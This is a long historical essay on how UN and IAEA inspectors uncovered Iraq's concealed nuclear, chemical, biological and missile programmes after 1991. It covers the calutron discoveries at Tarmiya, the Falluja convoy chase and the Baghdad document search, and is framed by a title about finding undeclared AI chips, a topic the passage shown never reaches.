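# How UN and IAEA inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden weapons programmes after 1991, and what their methods offer a search for undeclared AI chips

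## What the inspectors were sent to find and what powers they had

Between 1991 and 1998 international inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had agreed to give these up after losing the Gulf War, but then hid a large part of them. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN set up solely for this task, dealt with the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, handled the nuclear side through a small group called the IAEA Action Team.

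The war began when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. A coalition under American and Saudi command drove the Iraqi army out by 28 February 1991 and went no further. In *Iraq Disarmed*, Rolf Ekéus (2023), the Swedish diplomat who became UNSCOM's first chairman, writes that the coalition stopped because Washington feared a broken Iraq would open the Gulf to Iran. Saddam Hussein therefore kept his government, security services and conventional army. The inspectors worked in a defeated country that still governed itself and whose officials could obstruct them. The only precedent Ekéus finds is the Allied commission that disarmed Germany after the First World War.

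### What Iraq had to give up

The UN Security Council set the terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which it adopted on 3 April 1991 and Iraq accepted three days later. Iraq had to surrender all its chemical and biological weapons, along with the stocks of agents, the components and the sites where it researched or made them. It also had to surrender any nuclear weapons, material usable in them and the related laboratories and factories, as well as every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres.

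The missile limit was a compromise. Ekéus explained in an oral history (Ekéus and Krasno, 1998) that the Scud missiles Iraq bought from the Soviet Union flew 200 to 300 kilometres, and that Iraq had modified them to reach Tehran, Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Council wanted to end that threat but leave Iraq able to defend its borders, so it allowed Iraq to develop shorter-range missiles. Ekéus noticed a problem with this only later. A missile's range depends partly on the weight of its warhead, so one that carries ordinary explosive 100 kilometres can go much further with a light filling of chemical or biological agent.

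Iraq had fifteen days to submit a declaration, its own written account of what it held, how much, and where. Inspectors would then check the declaration against what they found and supervise the destruction or removal of everything on the forbidden list. This order put the burden of disclosure on Iraq. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), the commission's final account of its work, stresses this point because Iraq controlled the most basic information and inspectors who had to prove that something existed would often fail.

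The Council also let UNSCOM choose sites to inspect, whether or not Iraq had declared them. Most of the discoveries of the next seven years depended on this power.

Hardly anyone expected the inspections to last seven years. The Council allowed 45 days to draw up the disarmament plans and another 45 to carry them out. Ekéus took the job assuming it was a technical matter that would last about six months.

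### Who did what

The United States had wanted UNSCOM to take over the nuclear inspections too, Ekéus writes, because the IAEA had noticed nothing wrong in Iraq before the war. France and Britain insisted on a role for the agency. As a compromise, the Council gave the nuclear task to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, personally. This kept it away from the agency's governing bodies, which disliked intrusive inspections. Blix set up the Action Team on 15 April 1991 under Maurizio Zifferero, an Italian who had worked with Iraq on its civilian nuclear programme. Besides Zifferero, the team originally had three senior professionals and two clerical staff, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Leslie Thorne was a member of the team and led one of the 1991 inspections.

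UNSCOM kept a role in nuclear work. It designated the undeclared nuclear sites to be inspected, received most of the intelligence, and supplied the Action Team with transport and money. Its chairman reported directly to the Security Council, not to the UN Secretary-General as was usual.

Neither UNSCOM nor the IAEA could do the job alone. UNSCOM depended heavily on "supporting governments", which lent experts, flew reconnaissance aircraft, analysed samples and passed on intelligence. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), published by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, gives the details. At first UNSCOM's headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts. The Council had made Iraq liable for the costs, but frozen Iraqi assets did not cover them, and voluntary contributions filled the gap until a scheme for limited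 oil sales brought in regular money after mid-1996. Even in 1998, governments were lending over 40 of the roughly 60 people in the New York office. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes hard to demonstrate that these people answered only to the commission, and Iraq would exploit this weakness.

An exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq, in force from 14 May 1991, set out the inspectors' rights. They could go anywhere in Iraq and carry out no-notice inspections, in which the inspected party learns of the visit only as the team arrives or just before. They could copy records, photograph any item, interview people, take pictures from the air, and send samples abroad for analysis. No earlier arms inspectors had held comparable powers on paper, but within six weeks of the agreement taking effect, Iraqi guards were turning them away from a military camp.

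### What the IAEA had seen before the war

Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1969 and so had accepted regular IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on its declared nuclear material. Twice a year, inspectors went to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, where they visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to Thorne, these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest of the site, but the IAEA had no hard information about it. National governments held what little more information there was.

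Ekéus, who headed the other body, calls this record a complete failure and adds that the agency had praised Iraq's conduct as exemplary. His verdict is harsh, but the facts support most of it. The arrangement itself was partly at fault. The IAEA was checking that the material Iraq had declared stayed where it belonged, so Iraq could run a secret programme with other material in other buildings and still pass the checks year after year.

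There was no track record of inspection for the remaining weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, diplomats were still negotiating the one on chemical weapons, and no treaty covered missiles.

### The four programmes

Iraq's nuclear programme aimed to build a bomb, and the hardest step was enriching uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic weight) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to around 90 per cent for a weapon.

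Iraq's main secret method of enriching uranium was the calutron, a machine that uses a large magnet to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Operators vaporise a uranium compound, give the atoms an electric charge, and accelerate them into a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. At equal charge and voltage, the radius of the curve grows with the square root of the mass, so uranium-238 follows a curve about 0.6 per cent wider than uranium-235. After half a circle, the two land in separate collectors. Each machine yields very little, so a plant needs many of them, with enormous magnets and a great deal of electricity.

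The United States used calutrons in its wartime bomb project and then dropped them for a cheaper process, so some commentators dismissed the method as obsolete. Thorne thought they were wrong, because modern computers and magnet technology could greatly improve it for a state that did not mind the cost. Based on information from governments, the first inspectors were looking for centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Iraq was working on centrifuges and a chemical method as well as calutrons.

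Iraq had a large chemical weapons programme and had used the weapons against Iran during the war of 1980 to 1988. UNMOVIC's full compendium has chapters on the production of mustard, which blisters skin and lungs, and of the nerve agents tabun, sarin, cyclosarin and VX. The missile programme began with imported Scuds. Iraqi engineers extended their range to make the Al-Hussein, and also tried to build their own missiles. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes the biological programme as the last to start, much smaller than the chemical one, and the most secret.

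### The declarations of April 1991

Iraq submitted its first declarations on 18 April 1991. According to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, it admitted to some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. It also denied having any nuclear material usable in weapons, even though the IAEA had kept highly enriched uranium fuel for the Tuwaitha reactors under safeguards before the war. In a second nuclear declaration on 27 April, Iraq admitted for the first time to some nuclear material and facilities beyond those the agency knew about, but still left out its enrichment programme.

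Iraq left the gaps deliberately. UNSCOM reports that Iraq later acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial weapons and capabilities. A 1997 IAEA report, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how Iraq first tried to conceal its whole nuclear programme, stripping the calutron equipment out of Tuwaitha and a second site, Tarmiya. According to figures published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq also kept back two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological ones. The missile figure is consistent with the UN chronology, which records that in March 1992 Iraq declared 89 missiles beyond the original 53, so the first declaration had left out 63 per cent of the combined total. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed most of the undeclared weapons in the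 summer of 1991.

Secret destruction breached resolution 687 and made it much harder for inspectors to account for Iraq's weapons. Their basic tool was the material balance, a tally of what Iraq had made or bought, minus what it had used, what had been destroyed and what inspectors had found. Suppose Iraq declares that it made 1,000 shells and fired 600, and inspectors watch the destruction of 350. The remaining 50 may be in a bunker, lost, or a clerk's mistake, and inspectors cannot tell which from the tally. A worse flaw is that the tally would still leave 50 if Iraq had made 2,000 shells but declared only 1,000. UNSCOM warned that many of its balances rested on totals that Iraq had declared and nobody had verified. For biological weapons, it had no firm figures for either side of the calculation and gave no balance.

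### Why sanctions worked both ways

Since August 1990 the Security Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq, including the oil exports the country depended on. Under paragraph 22 of resolution 687, the export ban would end once the Council had approved a compensation programme for the damage done in Kuwait and agreed that Iraq had completed all the disarmament steps. Ekéus recalled that everyone assumed Iraq would accept this exchange, since giving up the weapons left over from the war seemed minor compared with regaining the oil trade.

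But the reward depended on the Council's agreement that nothing remained. Iraq could win that agreement with a full account, or with a partial one that inspectors believed, which would leave it with both the oil and some of the weapons. Once Iraq had lied, each new admission gave the Council another reason to doubt the rest of its account. Sanctions also made the hidden equipment more valuable, and UNMOVIC lists the wish to save valuable resources from destruction, particularly under sanctions, among Iraq's likely motives. The others it lists are the protection of foreign suppliers and senior officials, a possible intention to restart the programmes later, and the fear that other states would use inspections to spy. UNMOVIC could not establish which mattered most.

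Iraq also reversed the bargain by making its cooperation conditional on relief. It gave the Council until 10 October 1994 to lift the export ban, and later until 31 August 1995 to make progress towards lifting it. According to a White House timeline, Iraq's leaders decided on 5 August 1998 to stop cooperating until the Council lifted the oil embargo. By then the Council's permanent members had split, with Russia, France and China in favour of relief and the United States and Britain against.

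### What resolutions 707 and 715 added

After the first inspections showed that Iraq's April declarations were incomplete, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)* on 15 August. It demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of every programme, a phrase that became the title of each later Iraqi declaration. Iraq had to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any area, record or vehicle, stop moving and destroying evidence, and let the UN fly aeroplanes and helicopters over the whole country. It also had to halt all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Accounts conflict on whether and when Iraq accepted these terms. The Council read a letter of September 1991 as unconditional acceptance, but a UN mission in January 1992 found that Iraq was rejecting its obligations, and UNMOVIC dates acceptance to 1992.

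On 11 October 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 715* approved plans for ongoing monitoring of known sites and equipment through visits, cameras, tags and import notices. Many Iraqi factories had lawful uses, so the Council could not sensibly close them all. Ekéus gave the example of a compound used in both pesticides and nerve agents. The Council also asked for a system to track future sales to Iraq of goods with a possible weapons use, which was not set up until 1996. The monitoring plans had no end date, and Iraq called them unlawful and refused to accept them for two years.

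The main events are as follows. Most of the dates come from the UN chronology, which stops in July 1998. Later dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), a letter by Ekéus's successor (Butler 1998, in *The Iraq Crisis*), and the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | Security Council adopts resolution 687 |
| 18 and 27 April 1991 | Iraq submits its first declarations |
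| 14 May 1991 | First IAEA inspection under resolution 687 begins |
| 9 June 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first chemical weapons inspection |
| Late June 1991 | Inspectors chase and photograph trucks carrying calutron parts |
| 7 July 1991 | Iraq declares three enrichment methods |
| 15 August 1991 | Council adopts resolution 707 |
| Late September 1991 | Inspectors find nuclear weapons documents in Baghdad; a four-day stand-off follows |
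| 11 October 1991 | Council adopts resolution 715 |
| 19 March 1992 | Iraq admits to 89 more missiles and more chemical weapons |
| July 1992 | Iraq keeps inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture; large-scale destruction of chemical weapons begins |
| 26 November 1993 | Iraq accepts resolution 715 and the monitoring plans |
| 1 July 1995 | Iraq admits to an offensive biological weapons programme |
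| 8 August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan |
| 27 March 1996 | Council approves import monitoring in resolution 1051 |
| June 1996 | Iraq bars UNSCOM from sites under investigation for concealment |
| 13 November 1997 | Iraq orders UNSCOM's American staff to leave; inspectors return on 21 November |
| 23 February 1998 | UN and Iraq agree on special procedures for eight presidential sites |
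| 5 August and 31 October 1998 | Iraq suspends, then ends, cooperation |
| 14 November 1998 | Iraq promises full cooperation again |
| December 1998 | UNSCOM withdraws its inspectors; American and British air strikes follow |

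## Picking a site and reaching it before it was emptied

Iraq had left its enrichment programme out of both April declarations, so inspectors who went only where Iraq sent them would have found little. They needed their own list of sites to search and had to reach each one before Iraq cleared it. Robert Gallucci, the American official who served as UNSCOM's first deputy chairman, recalls in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Robert Gallucci* (1998) that the teams arrived in Baghdad with only their hotel's address and, without intelligence, had no way of knowing where else to go.

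### Where the targets came from

Most of the tips in 1991 came from the United States, with some from Britain. American intelligence agencies were keen to question inspectors when they came home, but Gallucci found the idea that the agencies would hand over anything sensitive in return "hilarious". He thought they took two or three months to change their minds. Even then, Washington decided what UNSCOM and the IAEA could be told, and briefers delivered it from a script, first in New York and then in Vienna. UNSCOM's staff could work with pictures from American U-2 aircraft once those flights began, but as far as Gallucci knew, they never received satellite photographs.

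Inspectors also passed information back to the intelligence agencies, and this exchange later exposed UNSCOM to accusations of spying. David Kay, a deputy leader of the IAEA Action Team, defends it in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). He argues that analysts who spend their days studying photographs and intercepted messages form a strange picture of a country, which improves only if someone who has walked around the site corrects it. Kay found that much of what the agencies believed was wrong, and he briefed them after each mission because he wanted better tips for the next one.

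Some tips had little evidence behind them. Before one trip, a young American analyst asked Gallucci to look at a building near the Tuwaitha research centre if he had time. It was not on her agency's list, and she had only a hunch that its location was odd. Gallucci took down the coordinates and, after finishing the day's planned work at Tuwaitha, directed the car there himself. His Iraqi escort called the building an abandoned army garage. It contained a large empty hall, where a bomb-disposal expert found the English words "Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission" on an overhead crane.

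This was almost certainly the site that Iraq called Al Hamath. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) describes a crane there with the same inscription and dates the visit to 24 June. Iraq first told the team that the site serviced trucks, then that it was a machine shop. Neither use needed the site's electricity supply of more than a megawatt or its large system for purifying and cooling water. The war had not damaged the two halls, but Iraq had stripped them to the walls and torn up parts of the concrete floor. One crane was strongly magnetised, and the inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

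Governments could have had a much older clue to the magnets. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and asked detailed questions about how one very large magnet was built. Andre Gsponer, a physicist there, guessed that Iraq meant to enrich uranium with calutrons, and in 1980 he named Iraq in a paper on the danger. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) argues that Western governments must have known and chose not to act. That goes beyond its evidence, because the engineer's questions showed only an interest in a technique, and nobody could have learned from them where Iraq would build a plant eight years later. Still, the episode makes the surprise of 1991 harder to excuse. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the Iraqi programme, told Kay he had expected, correctly, that nobody would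 look for a method the United States had dropped in the 1940s.

### Tarmiya

The first IAEA team went to Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, on 20 May 1991. Iraq said that the site's main building had made electrical transformers. The halls had been bombed and stripped, and the team found no equipment that could show whether this was true. Thorne writes that the inspectors were struck by how much electricity the site had been built to draw and how many identical distribution cabinets it had. The machines in a transformer factory have different power needs, so long rows of identical cabinets suggest long rows of identical machines, each drawing a lot of power.

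The inspectors photographed the buildings, and veterans of the American wartime calutron programme studied the pictures before the second team left for Iraq. That team returned to Tarmiya on 24 June knowing what to look for. The IAEA put the power supply to the main hall, building 33, at more than 100 megawatts, about the average demand of 100,000 homes. The building had clearly never had enough metal-shaping or coil-winding equipment to make transformers. It had purified, chilled water and four heavy travelling cranes. Two raised platforms ran along the hall, each five metres by sixty, with service connections for about a hundred machines.

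These figures are consistent. A hundred megawatts shared among a hundred machines is roughly a megawatt each. At Tuwaitha, the first team had noted that building 80, which Iraq described as a physics laboratory, had a 7.4-megawatt power supply. The inspectors thought the building had held between five and ten calutrons, which also gives about a megawatt per machine.

The neighbouring buildings filled in the rest of the process:

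- Building 245 looked like a smaller copy of building 33, with room for about twenty machines. The team took it for the second stage, which would enrich the product of the first.
- Building 57 was, according to Iraq, for cleaning parts. Its washing machines had rails two metres above the floor, at a convenient height for moving objects as heavy and as large as a calutron's vacuum chamber.
- Building 225 was, according to Iraq, for recovering heavy metals. The inspectors agreed, and took the metal to be uranium. They thought its huge air filters served both to save costly enriched material and to stop telltale particles from escaping.

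Any one of these could have had an innocent explanation. The inspectors relied on the combination because they could think of no other industry that would put such a power supply next to such a chemical plant.

The team was right about Tarmiya's purpose but wrong to conclude that it had never run and was six to eighteen months from starting up. David Albright, who took part in the nuclear inspections, corrects this in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), using Iraqi declarations and progress reports that inspectors seized later. Iraq had installed eight machines between February and September 1990. They worked badly and yielded about 685 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, far below weapons grade. The full plan was for 70 large machines in the first stage and 20 small ones in the second. From the empty building, the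 inspectors had estimated the second-stage number exactly and overestimated the first by less than half. Inspectors can estimate a stripped hall's capacity from its floor plan and wiring, but they need documents or laboratory samples to establish whether the machines ever ran.

Iraq knew that Tarmiya's power supply could give the plant away. According to Albright, it placed the substation about half a kilometre from the site and buried the lines between them to conceal how much electricity the plant used. This helped hide the plant from overhead cameras, but not from inspectors who could go inside and count cabinets.

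### The discs beside Tuwaitha

Shortly before the first inspectors reached Iraq in May, American photo interpreters noticed people burying a large amount of material just outside Tuwaitha. Bombers had hit the site hard, so the interpreters assumed the Iraqis were cleaning up and did not mention it to the inspectors. As the team was leaving the country, new pictures showed the Iraqis digging the material up and taking it away.

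One photo interpreter recognised the unusual disc shapes because, during the second week of the bombing, he had happened to work on pictures of another site outside Baghdad where they also appeared. Nobody had listed that site as nuclear, and he did not know what the discs were. But somebody had moved them from a site of unknown purpose, buried them while the inspectors were around, and dug them up once the inspectors had gone. Kay calls the discovery real luck, and it did depend on the same person having seen both sets of photographs. Information that Iraq had a calutron programme surfaced at about the same time, and the discs turned out to be parts of the calutrons' magnets.

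The IAEA quickly assembled a second team to confront Iraq, led by Maurizio Zifferero with Kay as his deputy. Everyone at the agency wanted to show Iraq the satellite photographs, as the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson had shown photographs to the Security Council during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The American officials supporting the inspections refused. Their government then treated satellite pictures as among its most closely guarded secrets. The appeal went up to Brent Scowcroft, the National Security Advisor, as he later confirmed to Kay. Kay understood that President Bush made the final decision, but Kay had no direct knowledge of this.

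The ban had the effect the inspectors feared. At a meeting in Baghdad that began around eleven at night, Iraqi officials said they had no idea what the team was talking about and asked the team to show them. They also objected to an inspection the next morning because it was a religious holiday. A deputy foreign minister remarked that it would be unfortunate if something happened to the team, which Gallucci took as a threat. He replied that the team would start in the morning.

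### Five days of announced visits

Under a rule Hans Blix had carried over from ordinary safeguards, the team had to tell Iraq where it was going at least 24 hours in advance, and 48 if possible. On 23 June the Iraqi escorts collected the inspectors from their hotel and took them to the wrong place. Gallucci remembers his assistant following the route with a map and compass and realising that they were driving past the target, while the Iraqis insisted they were not. Kay remembers the escorts saying that they knew their own country, until the inspectors took out a GPS receiver. Few people had seen one in 1991, but Kay never understood why the Iraqi officials were surprised, since Iraq had just lost a war to an army that used them.

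When the inspectors reached the right site, the Iraqis said that senior members of the government lived there and nobody could enter. Visiting the military camp next door required a day's notice. Meanwhile, the Iraqis moved the equipment to a camp across the road. When the inspectors went there, they could hear machinery at work inside, but the guards said the inspectors had not asked to visit that camp.

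While most of the team argued at the gate, Kay drove along the perimeter with another American and a driver from New Zealand. They stopped where the fence ran close to the noise, climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover, and photographed large objects of the expected shape over some bamboo. They then bluffed their way into a neighbouring base where Iraq trained its air-defence crews, got onto a roof with a better view, and took pictures for perhaps ten more minutes before security men made them leave.

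The dates in the IAEA report suggest that this camp was Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, where the team went on 23, 25 and 26 June. Iraq let the team in after three days and protests at the highest level, and by then the camp was empty. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that an American satellite had filmed cranes lifting dozens of the discs onto tank transporters, which carried them to another camp six miles away. Kay received the news in a coded message sent through the inspectors' base in Bahrain.

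On 26 June Blix called back Zifferero and much of the team. Kay stayed with five or six people, under orders to keep pressing.

### The road to Falluja

Kay had concluded that announced visits could not work, since Iraq would use the day's notice to move the equipment or find a reason to refuse. Iraqi security had bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, so he and his remaining colleagues discussed what to do while walking in circles beside noisy roads. Some wanted to go in unannounced at once, and others wanted to leave and report that Iraq was obstructing them. Kay chose something in between. The agencies believed they had found the discs again at a camp a little beyond the one he had already visited. When the Iraqis asked where he was going the next day, he said "toward" the old camp, expecting them to hear "to" and assume he meant the old camp itself.

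The inspectors usually travelled in a convoy with Iraqi cars in front and behind. Most of them rode in a bus that Kay assumed was bugged, while he travelled in a Land Rover. After the last police roadblock, his driver overtook the leading escorts, who chased the car with horns and lights, forced it to stop, and demanded to know where it was going. Kay said it was just a little further and agreed to follow them from then on. Because the escorts did not know the destination, they would drive past it.

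Kay almost missed the camp. He had never seen a photograph of it and had only a coded description, which put the landmarks on the wrong side of the highway. He says this happened because the photo interpreters had worked from a reversed image. He realised the mistake about 300 metres beyond the gate. The driver turned back across the grass between the carriageways, while the Iraqi escorts and the bus full of inspectors continued down the road.

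At the gate, Kay demanded entry in the name of the Security Council and set up his satellite telephone, threatening to call the Council if the guards kept him out. The base commander said that he could not let the team in without permission, but that there was nothing on his base and they were welcome to look at it from the water tower. Kay sent people up with binoculars and a video camera. Ninety seconds into the recording, dust rises at the far end of the camp, where heavy vehicles are leaving by the back.

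According to Kay, the photo interpreters had assured him that the camp's three entrances, all at the front, were the only ways out. But there was also an emergency exit, too small for them to see in the pictures. Kay sent inspectors after the convoy, which was already several miles away. Thorne writes that the only route led through village markets before it joined a motorway, but they caught up. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that some loads were uncovered, loading ramps hung loose, and several trucks had stalled. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air, but the inspectors kept taking pictures. Kay phoned Ekéus because he thought only the Security Council could protect people under fire.

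The inspectors left with close-up photographs of coils, vacuum chambers and the iron pole pieces of large magnets. Kay later heard that Iraq had executed the commander, who probably had not known what the security units had parked on his base.

Kay's and Thorne's accounts of 28 June differ on details. Kay counted more than 85 vehicles, while Thorne reports nearly a hundred. Kay says he sent three people up a tower inside the fence with the commander's consent, but Thorne says two inspectors climbed a nearby tower during the argument at the gate. They also differ on whether three people gave chase, as Kay says, or two. Kay was in charge at the site but was speaking nine years later. Thorne wrote within months but does not say that he was there. These differences do not affect the main finding, which the IAEA reported on 11 July from photographs that several team members had taken.

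### What Iraq admitted on 7 July

A high-level UN mission that included Blix went to Baghdad right after the chase but did not get a full declaration. The Security Council then set a deadline, and Iraq faced the prospect of tighter sanctions. On 7 July, nine days after the chase, Iraq gave the third inspection team a list of equipment and its locations.

Iraq now declared that it had worked on three ways of enriching uranium (calutron, centrifuge and chemical process) and on separating plutonium from reactor fuel. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate ore. The inspectors also learned of an unfinished duplicate of Tarmiya at a remote site in the north. Iraq still maintained that it had not broken the non-proliferation treaty or its safeguards agreement.

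To check all this, the inspectors went into the desert at the height of summer, because Iraq had buried most of the calutron equipment in scattered places. Iraq had tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick. The inspectors also visited the heavy workshops that had made the parts and estimated how many the workshops could have produced before the bombing. According to a United Nations document, the estimate matched the quantity Iraq had declared. This was a better check than counting what Iraq presented, because a large surplus of workshop capacity would have suggested that Iraq was still hiding machines.

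The declaration was still far from complete. It did not mention designing a bomb, and Iraq admitted to research on one only on 14 October, after inspectors had found the papers. Gallucci summed up the Iraqi position as "if you find it, you get to destroy it", and Iraq kept what inspectors did not find. Iraq had conceded the part of the programme that the photographs made undeniable, along with whatever it thought the inspectors were bound to discover next.

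### How surprise became normal practice

The inspectors had been entitled to arrive without notice since 14 May, but in June the IAEA's own habits stopped them. Its ordinary inspections were never a surprise, and many of its staff saw nothing wrong with that. Kay believed he would have lost his job if he had found nothing at Falluja.

Although Kay had succeeded, some of the IAEA's safeguards inspectors told him he had put their lives in danger, because other countries would now suspect them of planning the same thing. Officials of the American agency that inspected Soviet missile sites also objected, because their treaties allowed no unannounced visits. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union had depended on settling every detail in advance. Kay recalled one agreement that specified a yardstick for measuring vehicles as they left a factory and ruled out a tape measure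 in case it could be used for something else.

The shots at Falluja made safety a serious objection to unannounced inspections, but giving notice had just failed. The team gave notice between 23 and 26 June, and Iraq kept moving the equipment to another camp before the inspectors could reach it. On 28 June the team gave no notice and caught the same equipment on the road. The agency's leadership accepted the case for unannounced inspections in Iraq, and Blix's plan for long-term monitoring provided for them. Kay limited his claim to Iraq and did not suggest that the agency's other member states had agreed to anything similar.

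The chase also changed governments' attitudes. Gallucci thought that newspaper stories about trucks pursuing trucks and Iraqis shooting over the heads of unarmed UN staff kept money coming in. The stories also impressed the intelligence agencies, which now saw that inspectors would push when they met resistance. This mattered because agencies that risk a source to pass on a location want to know that inspectors will act on it.

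### Working rules

By September 1991 the inspectors had a routine, which Gallucci describes in his account of a raid on buildings in central Baghdad. In June they had met the Iraqis at about six in the evening to name the next day's sites and ask them to tell the guards. Now they told their escorts only to be at the hotel by 5.30 in the morning. When the escorts asked where they were going, the inspectors told them to follow. Other inspectors were already at the site to make sure nothing was removed before the team arrived. The team still took Iraqi escorts everywhere, because it would have been unwise not to, so the Iraqis knew the inspectors were on the move but not where they were going.

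*The inspectors tried to tell as few people as possible where they were going.* They suspected that Iraq was trying to learn their plans in New York as well as in Baghdad. At first they had no secure telephones, so they encoded messages by hand using two copies of the same novel. Team leaders also had to decide how much each member needed to know, and withheld the rest. Ekéus signed the papers designating a site in advance, and they took effect when Kay added his signature, which he could do at the gate.

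*Independent travel.* During the first visits the inspectors rode in Iraqi vehicles, which let the Iraqis choose the route and the pace. The Iraqis could also make the trips miserable. Gallucci remembered sitting with the windows up and no air conditioning in 110°F (43°C) heat. Within a few months UNSCOM had its own cars and drivers, and later German aircraft and helicopters. The satellite receiver was just as important, because it ended arguments about where the team was.

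*Inspectors should bring a way to call for help.* Kay set up the satellite telephone whenever the convoy stopped, partly for its effect on guards who had never seen one. A junior officer takes a greater risk in turning inspectors away if they can report it to UN headquarters immediately rather than that evening.

*Inspectors need to watch every way out, including those that are not on the plan.* The six inspectors at Falluja could not have surrounded the camp, even if they had known about the back gate. They used a high vantage point and a fast car instead. In September the inspectors had enough people to post around a building, each with a small video camera. They could not stop anyone from leaving, but they could film whatever came out, which often made removal pointless.

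All these precautions were meant to keep the warning time shorter than the time Iraq needed to clear a site. This was easier with the calutrons because they were hard to move. Their largest pole pieces were 4.5 metres across, according to Albright, and had to travel on tank transporters. Iraq could move them with a day's notice, but not within a few minutes. A few minutes could be enough to remove a box of files or a flask of bacteria, so surprise alone would not have caught them.

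### What could not be seen from above

The hunt of June 1991, sometimes remembered as a success for satellites, could not have happened without them, but the photographs misled the inspectors at nearly every step. Interpreters mistook the burial of the discs for tidying up. The agencies lost track of the equipment several times, missed the back gate, and reversed the directions to the front gate. In each case, people on the ground either made up for the error or suffered the consequences.

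Misjudging Al-Atheer, south of Baghdad, was a more serious mistake. Iraq had built it to develop the nuclear weapon itself, and had disguised it as an unfinished building site. The planners of the air war thought the main building was an empty shell, so they left it alone and bombed the cafeteria and some storehouses. Kay thought work at the site could easily have resumed. IAEA inspectors visited it in the summer of 1991, but Iraq did not admit its purpose until 21 October. Iraqi workers later blew it up under the inspectors' direction.

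Iraq also demolished buildings at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya that the bombing had spared, so that inspectors would take the rubble for war damage. The inspectors compared film from the attacking aircraft with what they found on the ground and could tell which buildings Iraq had destroyed itself. The demolition removed evidence, but it also showed them which buildings mattered to Iraq. The IAEA noted that the two buildings at Tuwaitha most closely linked to the calutrons had also been the most thoroughly levelled between its first and second visits.

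Inspectors can make that kind of inference only about a site they already suspect. Iraq meant the duplicate of Tarmiya, at Ash Sharqat, to survive if an enemy found the original. A Yugoslav company had helped to build Tarmiya, but only Iraqis worked on the duplicate. Albright thinks this improved its chances of staying hidden, since no foreign contractor could talk about it. Governments had also failed to recognise Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, before the war. Growing bacteria doesn't require a hundred-megawatt power supply or room-sized magnets, and from the air the plant could pass for the animal-feed factory that Iraq said it was. Inspectors had visited it for years before purchases of growth medium revealed its purpose.

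## Seizing documents and getting them out

In July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had worked on enriching uranium, but it still denied designing a bomb. Kay thought nobody who knew about the calutrons doubted their purpose, but his photographs showed only equipment. Iraq could keep denying what the equipment was for until somebody produced Iraqi documents that stated it. The sixth IAEA inspection team searched for such documents in Baghdad from 22 to 30 September.

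### The tip and the rehearsals

Over the summer Iraqi officials had learned that inspectors could enter any site and read whatever they found there, so they began collecting the most damaging papers and moving them from place to place. Jacques Baute, who later joined the IAEA as a weapons expert, describes this in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American national laboratory. Someone inside Iraq revealed where one or two of the temporary stores were, a government passed the locations to the IAEA, and the inspectors arrived while the papers were still there.

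Baute was not on the mission, but a press report from the time supports his account. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* describes the first building, next to the Al-Rashid Hotel, as a temporary store for the nuclear archive. Thorne attributes the find to a security lapse and says that the weapons project had secretly used both buildings the team searched. Both accounts can be true if officials were temporarily storing the papers in the project's own offices. Collecting the papers made them easier for Iraq to move, but it also meant that one informer could give away a great many of them at once.

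Gallucci had seen plenty of bad tips from individuals. In his Yale-UN Oral History Project interview, he recalls that people who wanted to cause trouble told the inspectors to dig up a grave, take a mosque apart or search a minister's home. This tip came from the American government, and he took it seriously enough to rehearse. He told The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, that he assembled a special team in Washington, added a few people from the IAEA, and planned the mission with experts in searching buildings. The team then held mock inspections in Bahrain with video cameras and two sets of radios. The Iraqis could intercept one set, and the inspectors kept the other, secure set for important messages.

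### The first building

On Monday 23 September the team set out before dawn for the first building, which had been bombed during the war. The lifts did not work, and a whole wall was missing on about the eighth floor. Some inspectors covered the exits with video cameras while the others searched for hours. In mid-morning Gallucci heard over the secure radio that they had found what they were looking for.

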